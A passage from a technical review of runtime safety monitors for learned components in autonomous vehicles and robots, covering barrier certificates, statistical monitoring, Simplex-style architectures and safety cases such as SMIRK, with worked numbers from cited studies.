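- its measurements of the pipeline's distance and direction are accurate to within a set limit

If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, the proof also assumes that it has not missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, the proof assumes instead that the obstacle is real and that its measured distance is accurate enough. Requiring all six assumptions at once would cause needless alarms. (The paper's printed formula swaps the assumptions about missed and false detections, contrary to its own explanation.)

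The vehicle may remain safe even when an assumption fails. The probability that all the relevant assumptions hold is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe, as long as the proof is correct. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, describe how to estimate this probability:

1. Prove safety under stated assumptions, and write down which combination of them is sufficient.
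2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate its confidence values.
3. Combine the monitors' values into one.

The simplest way to combine the monitors' probabilities is to multiply them. If one assumption holds with 90 per cent probability and the other with 80, the product is 72 per cent, which is correct if the assumptions fail independently. If murky water tends to violate both at once, both may hold in up to 80 per cent of cases, so the product is too low. If the two never fail together, both hold in only 70 per cent of cases, so the product is slightly too high.

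Small calibration errors can lower the guaranteed probability that both assumptions hold by much more than the errors themselves. If the probabilities reported by two monitors have a product of 90 per cent, each monitor reports at least 90 per cent. If each may be wrong by 5 percentage points, each assumption holds with a probability of at least 85 per cent, and the guaranteed probability that both hold is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 per cent. Ruchkin and colleagues proved this bound for two monitors, and it also requires the assumptions to be independent once the product is known.

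They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, monitoring the assumptions that the vehicle is in a verified state and that it behaves as its model predicts. In a third of the runs, a fin could jam and limit the vehicle's turns. They also tested it on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must gather speed to climb a hill. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the vehicle would meet its safety requirement.

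| Monitor | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Verified state only | 70% | 80% |
| Behaviour matches model only | 67% | 66% |
| Product of the two | 78% | 82% |
| Logistic regression on both | 76% | 83% |
| Bayesian estimate from both | 76% | 92% |

The product was better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. With the product, separate teams can build and calibrate the monitors. The last two methods require recordings of both monitors on the same runs, and for the underwater vehicle the Bayesian estimate made much better use of these. However, its probabilities were less accurate than the product's in both tests, so it is better at ranking situations by danger than at estimating how dangerous they are.

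Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to prevent overconfidence by penalising it more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overstated safety at any confidence level. For the mountain car, the largest overstatement stayed at about 18 percentage points, because one monitor's estimates had become more conservative on average but less conservative at high confidence. They suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final authority on safety.

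### Learning a certificate together with the controller

Engineers can also train a controller together with the function meant to prove it safe, rather than first training a network and then looking for assumptions under which they can prove something about it, as in the methods above. This function, a barrier certificate, gives each state a number B. In the version for systems without random disturbances, B must be zero or more in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones. Its rate of change must also be at least −B wherever B is not negative. B may then fall towards zero but cannot cross it, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

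Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a training objective with one term for each condition:

loss = mean of max(−B, 0) over starting states + mean of max(B, 0) over unsafe states + mean of max(−rate of change − B, 0) over states where B ≥ 0

For example, when B is 2, a fall of 1.5 per second adds nothing to the last term and a fall of 3 per second adds 1. Training can reduce this loss by changing the certificate or how the controller acts, so it favours controllers for which a certificate exists. This makes the method one of the closest forms of joint development.

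A low loss covers only the states sampled in training, so it doesn't prove that the certificate is valid for every state. If engineers know the vehicle's dynamics exactly, they can try to verify the certificate for all states. Yu and colleagues address the case where the dynamics aren't known exactly. Their monitor checks the vehicle in simulation and flags each state that is unsafe or violates one of the conditions, and both networks then train on the flagged states.

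In the main test, a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others initially spent 94.0 per cent of the time outside the unsafe states. Retraining on states flagged by the certificate monitor raised this to 99.1 per cent, compared with 96.6 per cent for a simpler monitor that flagged only unsafe states. The certificate monitor did better with fewer examples (548 instead of 878), probably because a violated condition can reveal a dangerous course before the drone is in danger. But the condition on the rate of change still held only 91 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent, so the repaired certificate proves nothing about the repaired controller.

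*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies a learned certificate locally while the system runs, without access to the controller. Local verification is a much smaller task than verifying the certificate for every state in advance.

### When disturbances are random

Gusts of wind or sensor noise can push a vehicle off course whatever the controller does, so engineers can usually only limit the probability of an accident. For this purpose they use a certificate in which a high value means danger. B is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state. In every safe state x, its expected value after the next step must not exceed its current value:

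E[B(next state) | current state = x] ≤ B(x)

Researchers call this the expected-decrease condition, although B may also stay level. It follows that

P(ever reaching an unsafe state) ≤ B(starting state)

To see why, suppose the system starts with B = 0.02 and stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. If 5 per cent of runs reached one, those runs alone would raise the average of B to at least 0.05. But the average can't rise above 0.02, so at most 2 per cent of runs become unsafe.

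Suppose B is 0.05 in some state, and in the next step it rises to 0.10 with 40 per cent probability and otherwise falls to 0.01. The expected value is 0.046, so the condition holds. If stronger wind increases the probability of a rise to 60 per cent, the expected value is 0.064, so the condition fails and the limit on the probability of an accident no longer applies.

### Testing the condition at every step

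A single rise in B is no evidence of a violation, because the condition concerns an average. The monitor has to test over many steps whether B tends to rise, and it should react as soon as there is enough evidence. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, repeated independently at each of 400 steps, would almost certainly give at least one false alarm.

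Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, solve this problem with a method that resembles betting. The monitor, published in October, starts each run with an evidence score of 1 and updates it at every step:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × change in B)

The stake λ is zero or more, and the monitor sets it before observing the change. If the condition holds, B is not expected to rise, so the score is not expected to grow. The probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the monitor checks. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5 per cent per run, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20.

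With a stake of 10, a rise from 0.05 to 0.10 multiplies the score by 1.5, and a fall to 0.01 multiplies it by 0.6. In the normal wind of the earlier example, the expected factor is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. In the stronger wind it is 1.14, so the expected score grows. The monitor increases the stake when B has recently been rising and sets it to zero when B has been falling. It also caps the stake at 1/B so that the score cannot become negative.

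Engineers can also vary the threshold during a run. A "patient" monitor starts with a high threshold that falls to 1/α by the end, so it ignores brief disturbances and the limit on false alarms still holds. An "impatient" monitor starts with a lower threshold and reacts sooner, but its limit on false alarms is weaker.

The limit applies to each run separately. To keep the probability of any false alarm in 100 runs below 5 per cent, the monitor could use a limit of 0.05 per cent per run, but the score would then have to reach 2,000, and detection would take longer.

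### Alarms and unsafe runs

Cao and colleagues first tested the monitor on two systems with certificates known to be valid, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. With the constant threshold, the highest rate of false alarms from any starting state was 0.9 per cent, well below the 5 per cent limit.

They then added a disturbance to one of these systems, which made its certificate invalid. The patient monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, although none became unsafe, because an alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong and does not necessarily predict danger. On another system, whose learned certificate was wrong from the start, 42.9 per cent of runs became unsafe without intervention and 22.7 per cent when the system stopped at the alarm. Stopping at the alarm therefore reduced unsafe runs by 47 per cent, which is the monitor's coverage.

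The last test used a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a large pre-trained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. Cao and colleagues added six faults, such as rotated commands or a constant push, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and its brakes locked. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 runs were unsafe. The first and last columns below follow from the paper's formulas and results.

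| Threshold | Limit on false alarms per run, if the certificate is valid | Unsafe runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 27% | 19 | 77% |
| Constant | 10% | 40 | 52% |
| Patient | 10% | 65 | 22% |

The impatient monitor missed some of the fastest failures, in which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. It raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 runs, so at least 54 alarms came in runs where the arm would have stayed in the workspace anyway. Stopping these runs prevented few task completions, because the faulty arm rarely finished its task. It completed 12 tasks without the monitor and 10 with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults.

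Cao and colleagues also used the recorded runs for retraining. For the system with the wrong certificate, they retrained the controller and certificate together, which reduced unsafe runs from 42.9 to 0.04 per cent and eliminated the alarms. For the robot arm, they corrected the network's commands, after which only one of the 180 runs was unsafe and the arm completed 101 tasks. But the arm's tests used the same faults and starting positions as before, so they don't show how the corrected arm would handle a new fault.

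## Letting the component and the monitor exchange information in operation

The methods so far connect the component and its monitor during development. Once the car is driving, the monitor only checks the component and overrides it when necessary. Suppose the car approaches a van parked in the next lane. The lidar monitor measures the van's position accurately but can't detect the painted line between the lanes, so it may brake. The monitor could avoid this needless stop by using the line's position as computed by the learned component, but then the component's errors could also affect the monitor.

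### What strict separation costs

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, chose to guard against missed obstacles because in each of four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, the car's system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. Their lidar monitor determines only how far away each obstacle is and which line on the road the car can't cross without hitting it. The monitor reads the learned layer's list of obstacles only to find obstacles missing from it. If the lidar shows an obstacle that is not on the list, and the car could hit it before stopping, the car brakes.

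The guarantee for stationary obstacles holds up to a maximum speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping. D depends on the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect the obstacle. In the simulations, a was 7.5 metres per second squared, L was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a car, 75 centimetres high. The limit was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h, which corresponds to a D of about 21 metres.

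Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. Below the limit, a car whose learned layer missed the obstacle did as well as one that braked fully from the start. They also tried the lidar algorithm on recordings from Waymo's cars, where it missed none of 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison had flagged 163 possible misses, but manual inspection showed that 153 were due to inaccurate labels and the other 10 came from one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. The recordings cover only 16 scenes in clear weather, and successive scans show the same obstacles, so the test included fewer than 7,565 distinct obstacles. By their rule of thumb, dense fog would reduce a lidar's range from 100 metres to 1 metre.

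The drawback is that the simulated car braked more with the monitor than without it when there was an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that this is a general problem. They want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents in a wide range of conditions, and they doubt that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can meet all three requirements. In falling snow, a monitor that reacts to a few nearby lidar reflections will stop the car for snowflakes, while one that requires many reflections may miss a motorcycle. Distinguishing snow from obstacles takes a more complex algorithm, which is harder to verify.

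### Returning the constraint to the component

Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 design by Bansal and colleagues, lets information flow in both directions. When the monitor, which they call the safety layer, objects to an action, the exchange has six steps:

1. The learned layer proposes an action, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The safety layer checks the action against its constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
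3. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the violated constraint back, for instance as the position of an obstacle.
4. The learned layer computes a new action, perhaps a lane change.
5. The safety layer checks the new action. If it passes, the car carries it out.
6. If it fails, the car brakes.

Every action the car carries out either has passed the check or is the fallback, so safety doesn't depend on how well the learned layer uses the constraint. The proof assumes nothing about the neural network, but it does assume that the check never accepts an unsafe action and that the safety layer operates under the conditions for which its designers verified it. It also assumes that the fallback is always available and keeps the car in states from which it remains available.

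However, the theorem covers only one decision at a time. For a whole drive, the check must also reject any action that would leave the fallback unable to stop the car, as the switching rule does in the classical Simplex architecture. If the braking car's planner takes 0.1 seconds to replan, the car travels another 1.4 metres at 50 km/h, so the exchange must begin 16.6 metres from the obstacle instead of 15.2, or the fallback will start too late.

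### Which learned outputs the monitor may use

Sending learned outputs to the monitor is riskier, because a wrong output can mislead it. To decide which outputs are admissible, Bansal and colleagues draw the car's software as a graph. An arrow leads from one function to another if the second depends on the first, so faults can spread along the arrows. The rule depends on how a function is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

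- **Independent functions:** No path of arrows leads from the function to the detector or from the detector to the function. The monitor may use the output. Lane detection is the main example.
- **Upstream functions:** The detector depends on the function, which might be a program that prepares the camera images. The monitor may not use the output, because a single fault could then make both the detector and the monitor miss an obstacle.
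- **Downstream functions:** The function depends on the detector, as a route planner does. Using its output would create a loop in the graph, which the proof doesn't cover. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case and leave its analysis to future work.

If lane detection is correct and only the obstacle detector fails, the guarantee is the same as under strict separation. If both fail, neither design guarantees safety, but the graph gives the probability of a driving failure. f₁ is the probability that a lane error causes a driving failure by itself, and f₂ is the probability that a missed obstacle causes one when no monitor corrects it. With the exchange, f₃ is the probability that the lane error also makes the monitor fail.

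- strict separation: f₁
- exchange: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃
- no monitor: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

With the exchange, the missed obstacle can cause a failure only if the lane error has also disabled the monitor, so f₂f₃ replaces f₂. If f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.2, the probability of failure is 0.50 with strict separation, 0.5 + 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.59 with the exchange and 0.95 without a monitor. The exchange reduces the monitor's protection when both functions fail, but it also reduces needless stops when lane detection works.

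### Tests in two simulators

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in CARLA. The learned layer was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into driving commands. The safety layer divided the road into zones. It braked for an obstacle in the car's own lane, released the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignored those farther away.

The experiment simulated a missed obstacle by replaying commands recorded from the network on an empty road, this time with a stationary obstacle present. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten with it in a neighbouring lane.

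| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs completed | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Strict separation | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Monitor with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Lane information raised the completion rate from 0.1 to 0.7. If the two designs were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in fifty such experiments. No car collided with the obstacle in the next lane, but this is weak evidence of safety, because the learned layer without a monitor didn't collide with it either. The monitor with lane information stopped three runs, and in all three the obstacle seemed to extend slightly into the car's lane.

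The fault injection also made the test easier for the exchange. Replaying old commands simulates a missed obstacle without disturbing the network, which could still detect the lanes normally in daylight and clear weather. The experiment therefore couldn't test what happens when one cause disturbs both functions. The lidar delivered only two scans a second, and half a second of delay would lower the speed limit in the earlier example from 64 to about 52 km/h.

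TransFuser++ can't accept constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning with a separate planner in a different simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an undetected obstacle in its lane, succeeding when the planner began a lane change before the car reached the braking zone. They compare this result with the CARLA runs, where every car with a monitor stopped behind the obstacle. But they don't report how often the nuPlan planner succeeded without the exchange, so some of the improvement may come from the planner.

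Nobody has yet tested both directions of information exchange in one car. A lane error could affect both at once, because a monitor that wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane neither brakes nor triggers replanning.

### Two outputs from one encoder

Lane detection counts as independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, but the two can share an encoder, the part of a network that turns sensor data into internal features. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) presents TransFuser++, whose single encoder was trained to support several outputs, including a bird's-eye map with lane markings and boxes around vehicles.

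If the graph shows the encoder separately, the encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector. A fault in the encoder can also reach the monitor through the lane output. The rules forbid a direct link from the encoder to the monitor but not this indirect path. The theorem remains valid because it guarantees safety only when lane detection is correct, but that guarantee is of little use if lane detection tends to fail when the detector misses an obstacle.

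At least one product has a similar design. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied openpilot, a driver-assistance system in which one network estimates both the lanes and the position of the vehicle ahead. They changed two bits in the network's stored weights, chosen to distort the planned path as much as possible. When the fault was timed for dangerous moments, 85.5 per cent of 400 simulated drives ended in an accident, while changing two random bits caused none. The experiment shows that a tiny fault in shared weights can be dangerous, and such a fault persists from one image to the next. It doesn't show how often the lane and vehicle outputs fail together.

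A shared encoder doesn't make all outputs fail equally, though. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) tested a network with one encoder and four outputs. One output detects objects, and another labels each pixel as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on. They made small changes to 100 test images, designed to disrupt one output, and measured the effect on the others.

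| Change to the images | Loss in pixel-labelling score | Loss in object-detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on pixel labels | 87% | 38% |
| Attack on object detection | 15% | 72% |
| Slight blur | 4% | 34% |

The attacks represent a worst case that ordinary driving may never produce. The blur is more realistic, and its effect supports exchanging information, because object detection became much worse while pixel labelling hardly changed. Jaeger and colleagues similarly observed that when an earlier version of their network steered into the opposing lane, its map of the road was still quite accurate. But average scores can't show whether the remaining lane errors occur on the same images as the missed obstacles.

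To find out, a team would have to count both kinds of error on the same images. *MSC-Bench* (2025) provides 16 kinds of weather and sensor disturbance for testing object detection and road mapping. It tests separate models for the two tasks, so a team would need to apply the disturbances to the network it plans to use.

The network's own uncertainty can give a further indication. One way to estimate it is to run the network repeatedly on the same image while randomly switching off neurons. *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) proves that if the uncertainties of two outputs vary together across these runs, the cause must be the shared encoder, because randomness in each output's own layers can't produce such a link. A monitor could ignore lane information whenever the two uncertainties rise together, but the repeated runs take extra computing time and don't reveal encoder errors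 when uncertainty is low.

### How much coinciding errors can add

Giving lane detection its own encoder would remove one common cause but leave others. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, trained image classifiers with separate data, designs and starting weights. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Using different sensors reduced the correlation more but didn't make the errors independent. The networks all performed the same task on small images, so the correlation between lane and obstacle errors could be quite different.

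The figure still illustrates the risk. Suppose the car meets a million obstacles, and lane detection and obstacle detection each fail on 1,000 of them. Both functions fail on about one obstacle if their errors are independent, and on about 600 if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The table gives driving failures per million obstacles, using the earlier values f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.2.

| Probability that a lane error causes a failure by itself (f₁) | Correlation of errors | Strict separation | Exchange | No monitor |
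|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 500 | 554 | 1,130 |
| 1% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 910 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 10 | 117 | 905 |

Bansal and colleagues defend their assumption of correct lane detection by comparing it to the assumption that the brakes work, since a car that can't detect lanes is unsafe whatever its monitor does. This is plausible for large or lasting errors. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) notes that a planner may drive across a road boundary missing from its map, or stop or swerve for one that doesn't exist. The exchange therefore adds little in the upper half of the table, where lane errors are dangerous in themselves.

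But steering may tolerate errors that emergency braking can't. The car may stay in its lane if the lane estimate is wrong for half a second, but if the monitor assigns a stationary lorry to the next lane during that time, the car loses 7 metres of braking distance at 50 km/h. In the lower half of the table, where lane errors are almost harmless to steering, correlated errors make the exchange nearly twelve times as dangerous as strict separation. Even then, the monitor prevents most of the failures that would occur without it. Whether fewer needless stops justify the added risk depends on f₁ and on how often the errors coincide, neither of which the experiments measured.

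### Moving obstacles and misaligned sensors

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and, as Bansal and colleagues point out, those moving away from the car. They consider it suitable for motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. But a vehicle in the next lane can change lanes, and the monitor initially responds to it only by releasing the accelerator.

Some braking that looks needless in a test with stationary obstacles may be a sensible precaution in traffic. Perception Simplex accounts for where an obstacle could move before the car stops when it estimates the risk of a collision. A car braking from 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres, most of the width of a lane. A monitor that discounts the next lane would need another rule for pedestrians and for vehicles that cut in.

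Bansal and colleagues also assume that all sensors work correctly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that using several sensors may not help if a fault affects their data before the system combines it. For instance, software can freeze or delay images, and a calibration error can shift positions while each sensor appears to work. The exchange makes the monitor more sensitive to such shifts, because it compares an obstacle's position with a lane line computed partly from camera images. If the camera and lidar are misaligned by 3 degrees, a line 20 metres ahead may appear about a metre from its true position relative to the obstacle. That could place an obstacle in the wrong lane even if the lidar and the lane detector both work.

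### Making the component supply evidence

A monitor can require evidence for a learned output instead of accepting it unchecked. In the architecture of Jackson and colleagues, the main controller submits a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains selected sensor data, which the sensor signs so that the controller can't alter them, and may also contain the controller's interpretation of the data. The monitor checks whether the evidence supports the action.

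In snow, for example, the controller removes the lidar points that it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest. The monitor then checks three things:

- Every remaining point is at least the stopping distance away.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the car's path.
- No gap between them is large enough to hide an obstacle above a set size.

If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and removes the branch's points, it leaves a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. They proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of code were correct. The controller and the libraries it used had 2,162 lines.

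They also built monitors that check lane lines against the camera image. One of them also uses lidar data to confirm that the supposed lines lie flat on the ground. They hadn't formally verified these monitors, but such a check could make the exchange safer. Suppose the check detects nine out of ten lane errors that would otherwise mislead the braking monitor, which then brakes as it would without lane information. In the earlier example, f₃ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the probability of failure when both functions fail drops from 0.59 to 0.509, close to the 0.50 of strict separation.

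Requiring evidence can also cause needless stops. A paper bag can leave the same gap in the lidar points as a rock, so the monitor can't tell them apart. If a software fault prevents the controller from producing a valid certificate, the car stops even on a clear road.

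## Arguing that the pair is safe and keeping the argument valid after changes

The maker of the braking car has to show an assessor that the detector and its monitor are safe together, and do so again after each update. The accident rate depends on which of the detector's hazards the monitor catches, so separate reports on the detector and the monitor are not enough.

### Claims about the braking car

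Suppose the top claim is that the car, with version 7 of its detector and version 3 of its monitor, has at most 10⁻⁷ accidents an hour on dry roads by day. The accident formula divides this into smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector alone creates at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ hazards an hour | Tests with the monitor off | The test routes had few cyclists |
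| The monitor detects 99.95% of these hazards in time | Simulated hazards created by version 7 | The simulated lidar data are too clean |
| Braking then avoids the crash in 99.95% of cases | Tests on a track | The test cars had new tyres |
| Neither part delays or misleads the other, and the coverage figure includes causes that disable both | Timing tests and counts of joint errors | The tests left out low sun |
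| False alarms cause at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents an hour | Long drives without hazards | The drives had little traffic behind the car |
| The system switches itself off in rain and darkness | Tests of the rain and light sensors | The rain sensor reacts slowly |

The first three claims together allow 5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents an hour, and false alarms account for the rest of the limit. The version numbers matter because the evidence for most of the claims applies only to this detector paired with this monitor.

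Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who provide templates for arguments of this kind, call the entries in the last column "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recorded crash that the monitor should have prevented. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim, as the new tyres do. Engineers write each defeater into the argument and answer it with further claims and evidence.

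The claim about rain and darkness is easy to neglect. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, turns an assume-guarantee contract into a failure rate that engineers can measure:

failure rate = inputs where the assumptions hold but the output violates the guarantee ÷ inputs where the assumptions hold

A team can lower this rate without improving the detector. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors on 10,000 images, a failure rate of 1 per cent, and 80 of those errors are on the 1,000 images with fog. If the team adds "no fog" to the assumptions, the foggy images are no longer counted and the rate falls to 20 ÷ 9,000, or 0.22 per cent, but the car still meets fog. The lower figure is useful only if the monitor recognises fog and the fallback can cope with it. Burton notes that engineers must also argue that the assumptions are valid and will remain so in operation.

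### How the support becomes circular

Suppose the detector's developers accept weak results in fog because they expect the monitor to intervene, and the monitor's developers leave fog out of their tests because the detector was trained on foggy images. Either decision could be reasonable by itself, but together they leave nobody with evidence that the car is safe in fog.

Circular support can also arise when a team calculates error rates. Suppose the detector alone makes 1,000 errors in a million images and the monitor rejects 900 of them. A team tests the detector with the monitor switched on, counts 100 errors and records this as the detector's own total. It then applies the monitor's coverage of 90 per cent and predicts 10 errors. This prediction is too low because the team has counted the monitor's effect twice, and the true number is 100.

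Separate test data prevent the second mistake. The team measures the detector with the monitor off, then measures the monitor on the resulting hazards, then tests both together on new situations that neither set of developers has used. If the joint test produces far more accidents than the first two results predict, either one of those results is wrong or the parts interfere with each other.

A proof about the monitor can also remove the circular dependency if it holds for any component. For example, the proof for a shield that checks braking distance needs a correct model of the vehicle and the obstacles' positions, but no evidence about the controller. The safety argument for the controller can then rely on the shield without becoming circular.

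When both parts need assumptions, engineers can write them down as conditions. For example, they might state that the detector is accurate enough while visibility exceeds 100 metres, and that the monitor detects lower visibility within half a second, whatever the detector reports. The second condition must have its own evidence. If the monitor estimates visibility from the detector's confidence, the argument is circular again.

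### SMIRK, a published safety case for a pair

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for a pair of this kind, together with the software and the data. SMIRK is an emergency brake for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Its operating conditions are deliberately easy: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It works in five steps:

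1. A radar reports an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image is out-of-distribution.
4. A set of rules checks whether the result is plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not flying.
5. If every check succeeds, the car brakes with full force.

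The monitor in this system stops the car from braking for something like a traffic cone and leaves control with the human driver. A false alarm from the monitor therefore means that the car does not brake automatically for a real pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose this arrangement after a hazard analysis, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but cannot counteract needless emergency braking.

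The safety case treats the network, the monitor and the rules as one component with common requirements. To support it, Borg and colleagues generated images of eight human figures and five geometric shapes. They developed the system with three of the figures, tested it internally with two others and kept the last three for verification. A company that had no part in developing the network ran the verification.

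| Measure | Limit | Internal test: network → pair | Verification: network → pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% → 95.9% | 96.1% → 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% → 0.31% | 0.18% → 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% → 0.012% | 0.21% → 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with at least two misses | at most 3% | 0.21% → 0.24% | 0.13% → 2.3% |

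The network alone produces too many false detections, so only the pair can meet the requirements. However, the monitor also causes more missed pedestrians, and the internal test greatly underestimated this effect. The monitor caused 20 additional misses within 50 metres in that test, compared with 2,762 in verification. A team without separate verification data would have concluded that the monitor had almost no side effects.

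Borg and colleagues conclude that the pair meets all its requirements, but their results for male pedestrians cast doubt on this. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 involved male pedestrians, and the only male adult in the verification data was a construction worker. Each figure appears in about a third of the images, so the pair missed the worker in roughly 8 per cent of the images that showed him within 50 metres, above the limit of 7 per cent. This is probably because the autoencoder had trained on only three figures, none of them in work clothes. Borg and colleagues calculated a separate miss rate for the child, 0.81 per cent, but not for the worker.

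The evaluation also uses a looser limit on sequences than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences have no more than one miss in five images, which allows 1 per cent to fail, but the evaluation allows 3 per cent. Under the written requirement, the network alone passes in verification and the pair fails.

The tests of the whole car were more favourable. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, the car began to brake at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, so the car could not avoid a collision even by braking at once. The safety case therefore needs a claim about the brakes as well as one about detection.

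The car also never braked for a geometric shape in 13 scenarios and 13 slightly altered versions of them. Even if these were 26 independent trials, they would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car brakes needlessly in fewer than 11 per cent of such encounters. The altered versions are not really independent, and the four simple shapes poorly represent what a car might meet on a country road.

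Two design decisions also limit the safety claims that the image results can support. Once the monitor rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object in all later images, so a single mistake can keep the car from ever braking for a pedestrian. An assessor would want to know what share of pedestrians the monitor rejects at least once. The monitor is also inactive for objects closer than 10 metres, because the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish shapes from pedestrians at that range.

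### Where existing methods would place the argument

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

1. Define the component's role and its share of the system's safety requirements.
2. Translate these requirements into measurable ones for the model.
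3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Verify it with data kept separate from development.
6. Integrate it into the system, test it there and monitor it in use.

Each stage has a template for part of the argument. SMIRK's developers put the pair through these stages as one unit, which tests the combined behaviour directly. A team could instead make one case for the detector and another for a learned monitor, and join them in the safety case for the whole car. This would make it easier to find the cause of a failure, but neither case would cover how the two components interact.

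The template for the first stage assumes that engineers have already assigned the component the right share of the safety requirements. For a pair, this assumption can hide circular reasoning. If engineers allow the detector 5 × 10⁻⁵ hazards an hour because the monitor has 99.9 per cent coverage, and they measured that coverage with the previous detector, the new detector's requirement depends on evidence about a different component. Engineers should therefore state the coverage claim explicitly in the argument, with the version number of the detector used to measure it.

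The fifth stage needs care for a similar reason. Paterson and colleagues recommend verification data that contain more difficult cases than ordinary operation does. Such data help engineers find failures, but they distort measured coverage unless the results are weighted. In the earlier example, the monitor's coverage was 78 per cent with 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, but it would be 52.5 per cent in a test with equal numbers of each.

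The 2021 templates of Bloomfield and colleagues treat the monitor as a separate part of the argument. They divide the monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. In the braking car, these could be a check for fog, a check that the camera works and a lidar check on the distance to obstacles. Engineers must also justify the claim that the guards together are sufficient. Separate templates cover the joint performance of sensor and monitor and the handling of later changes. These templates suit a jointly developed pair better than AMLAS alone, but AMLAS gives more guidance on data and training.

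### When the monitor might be perfect

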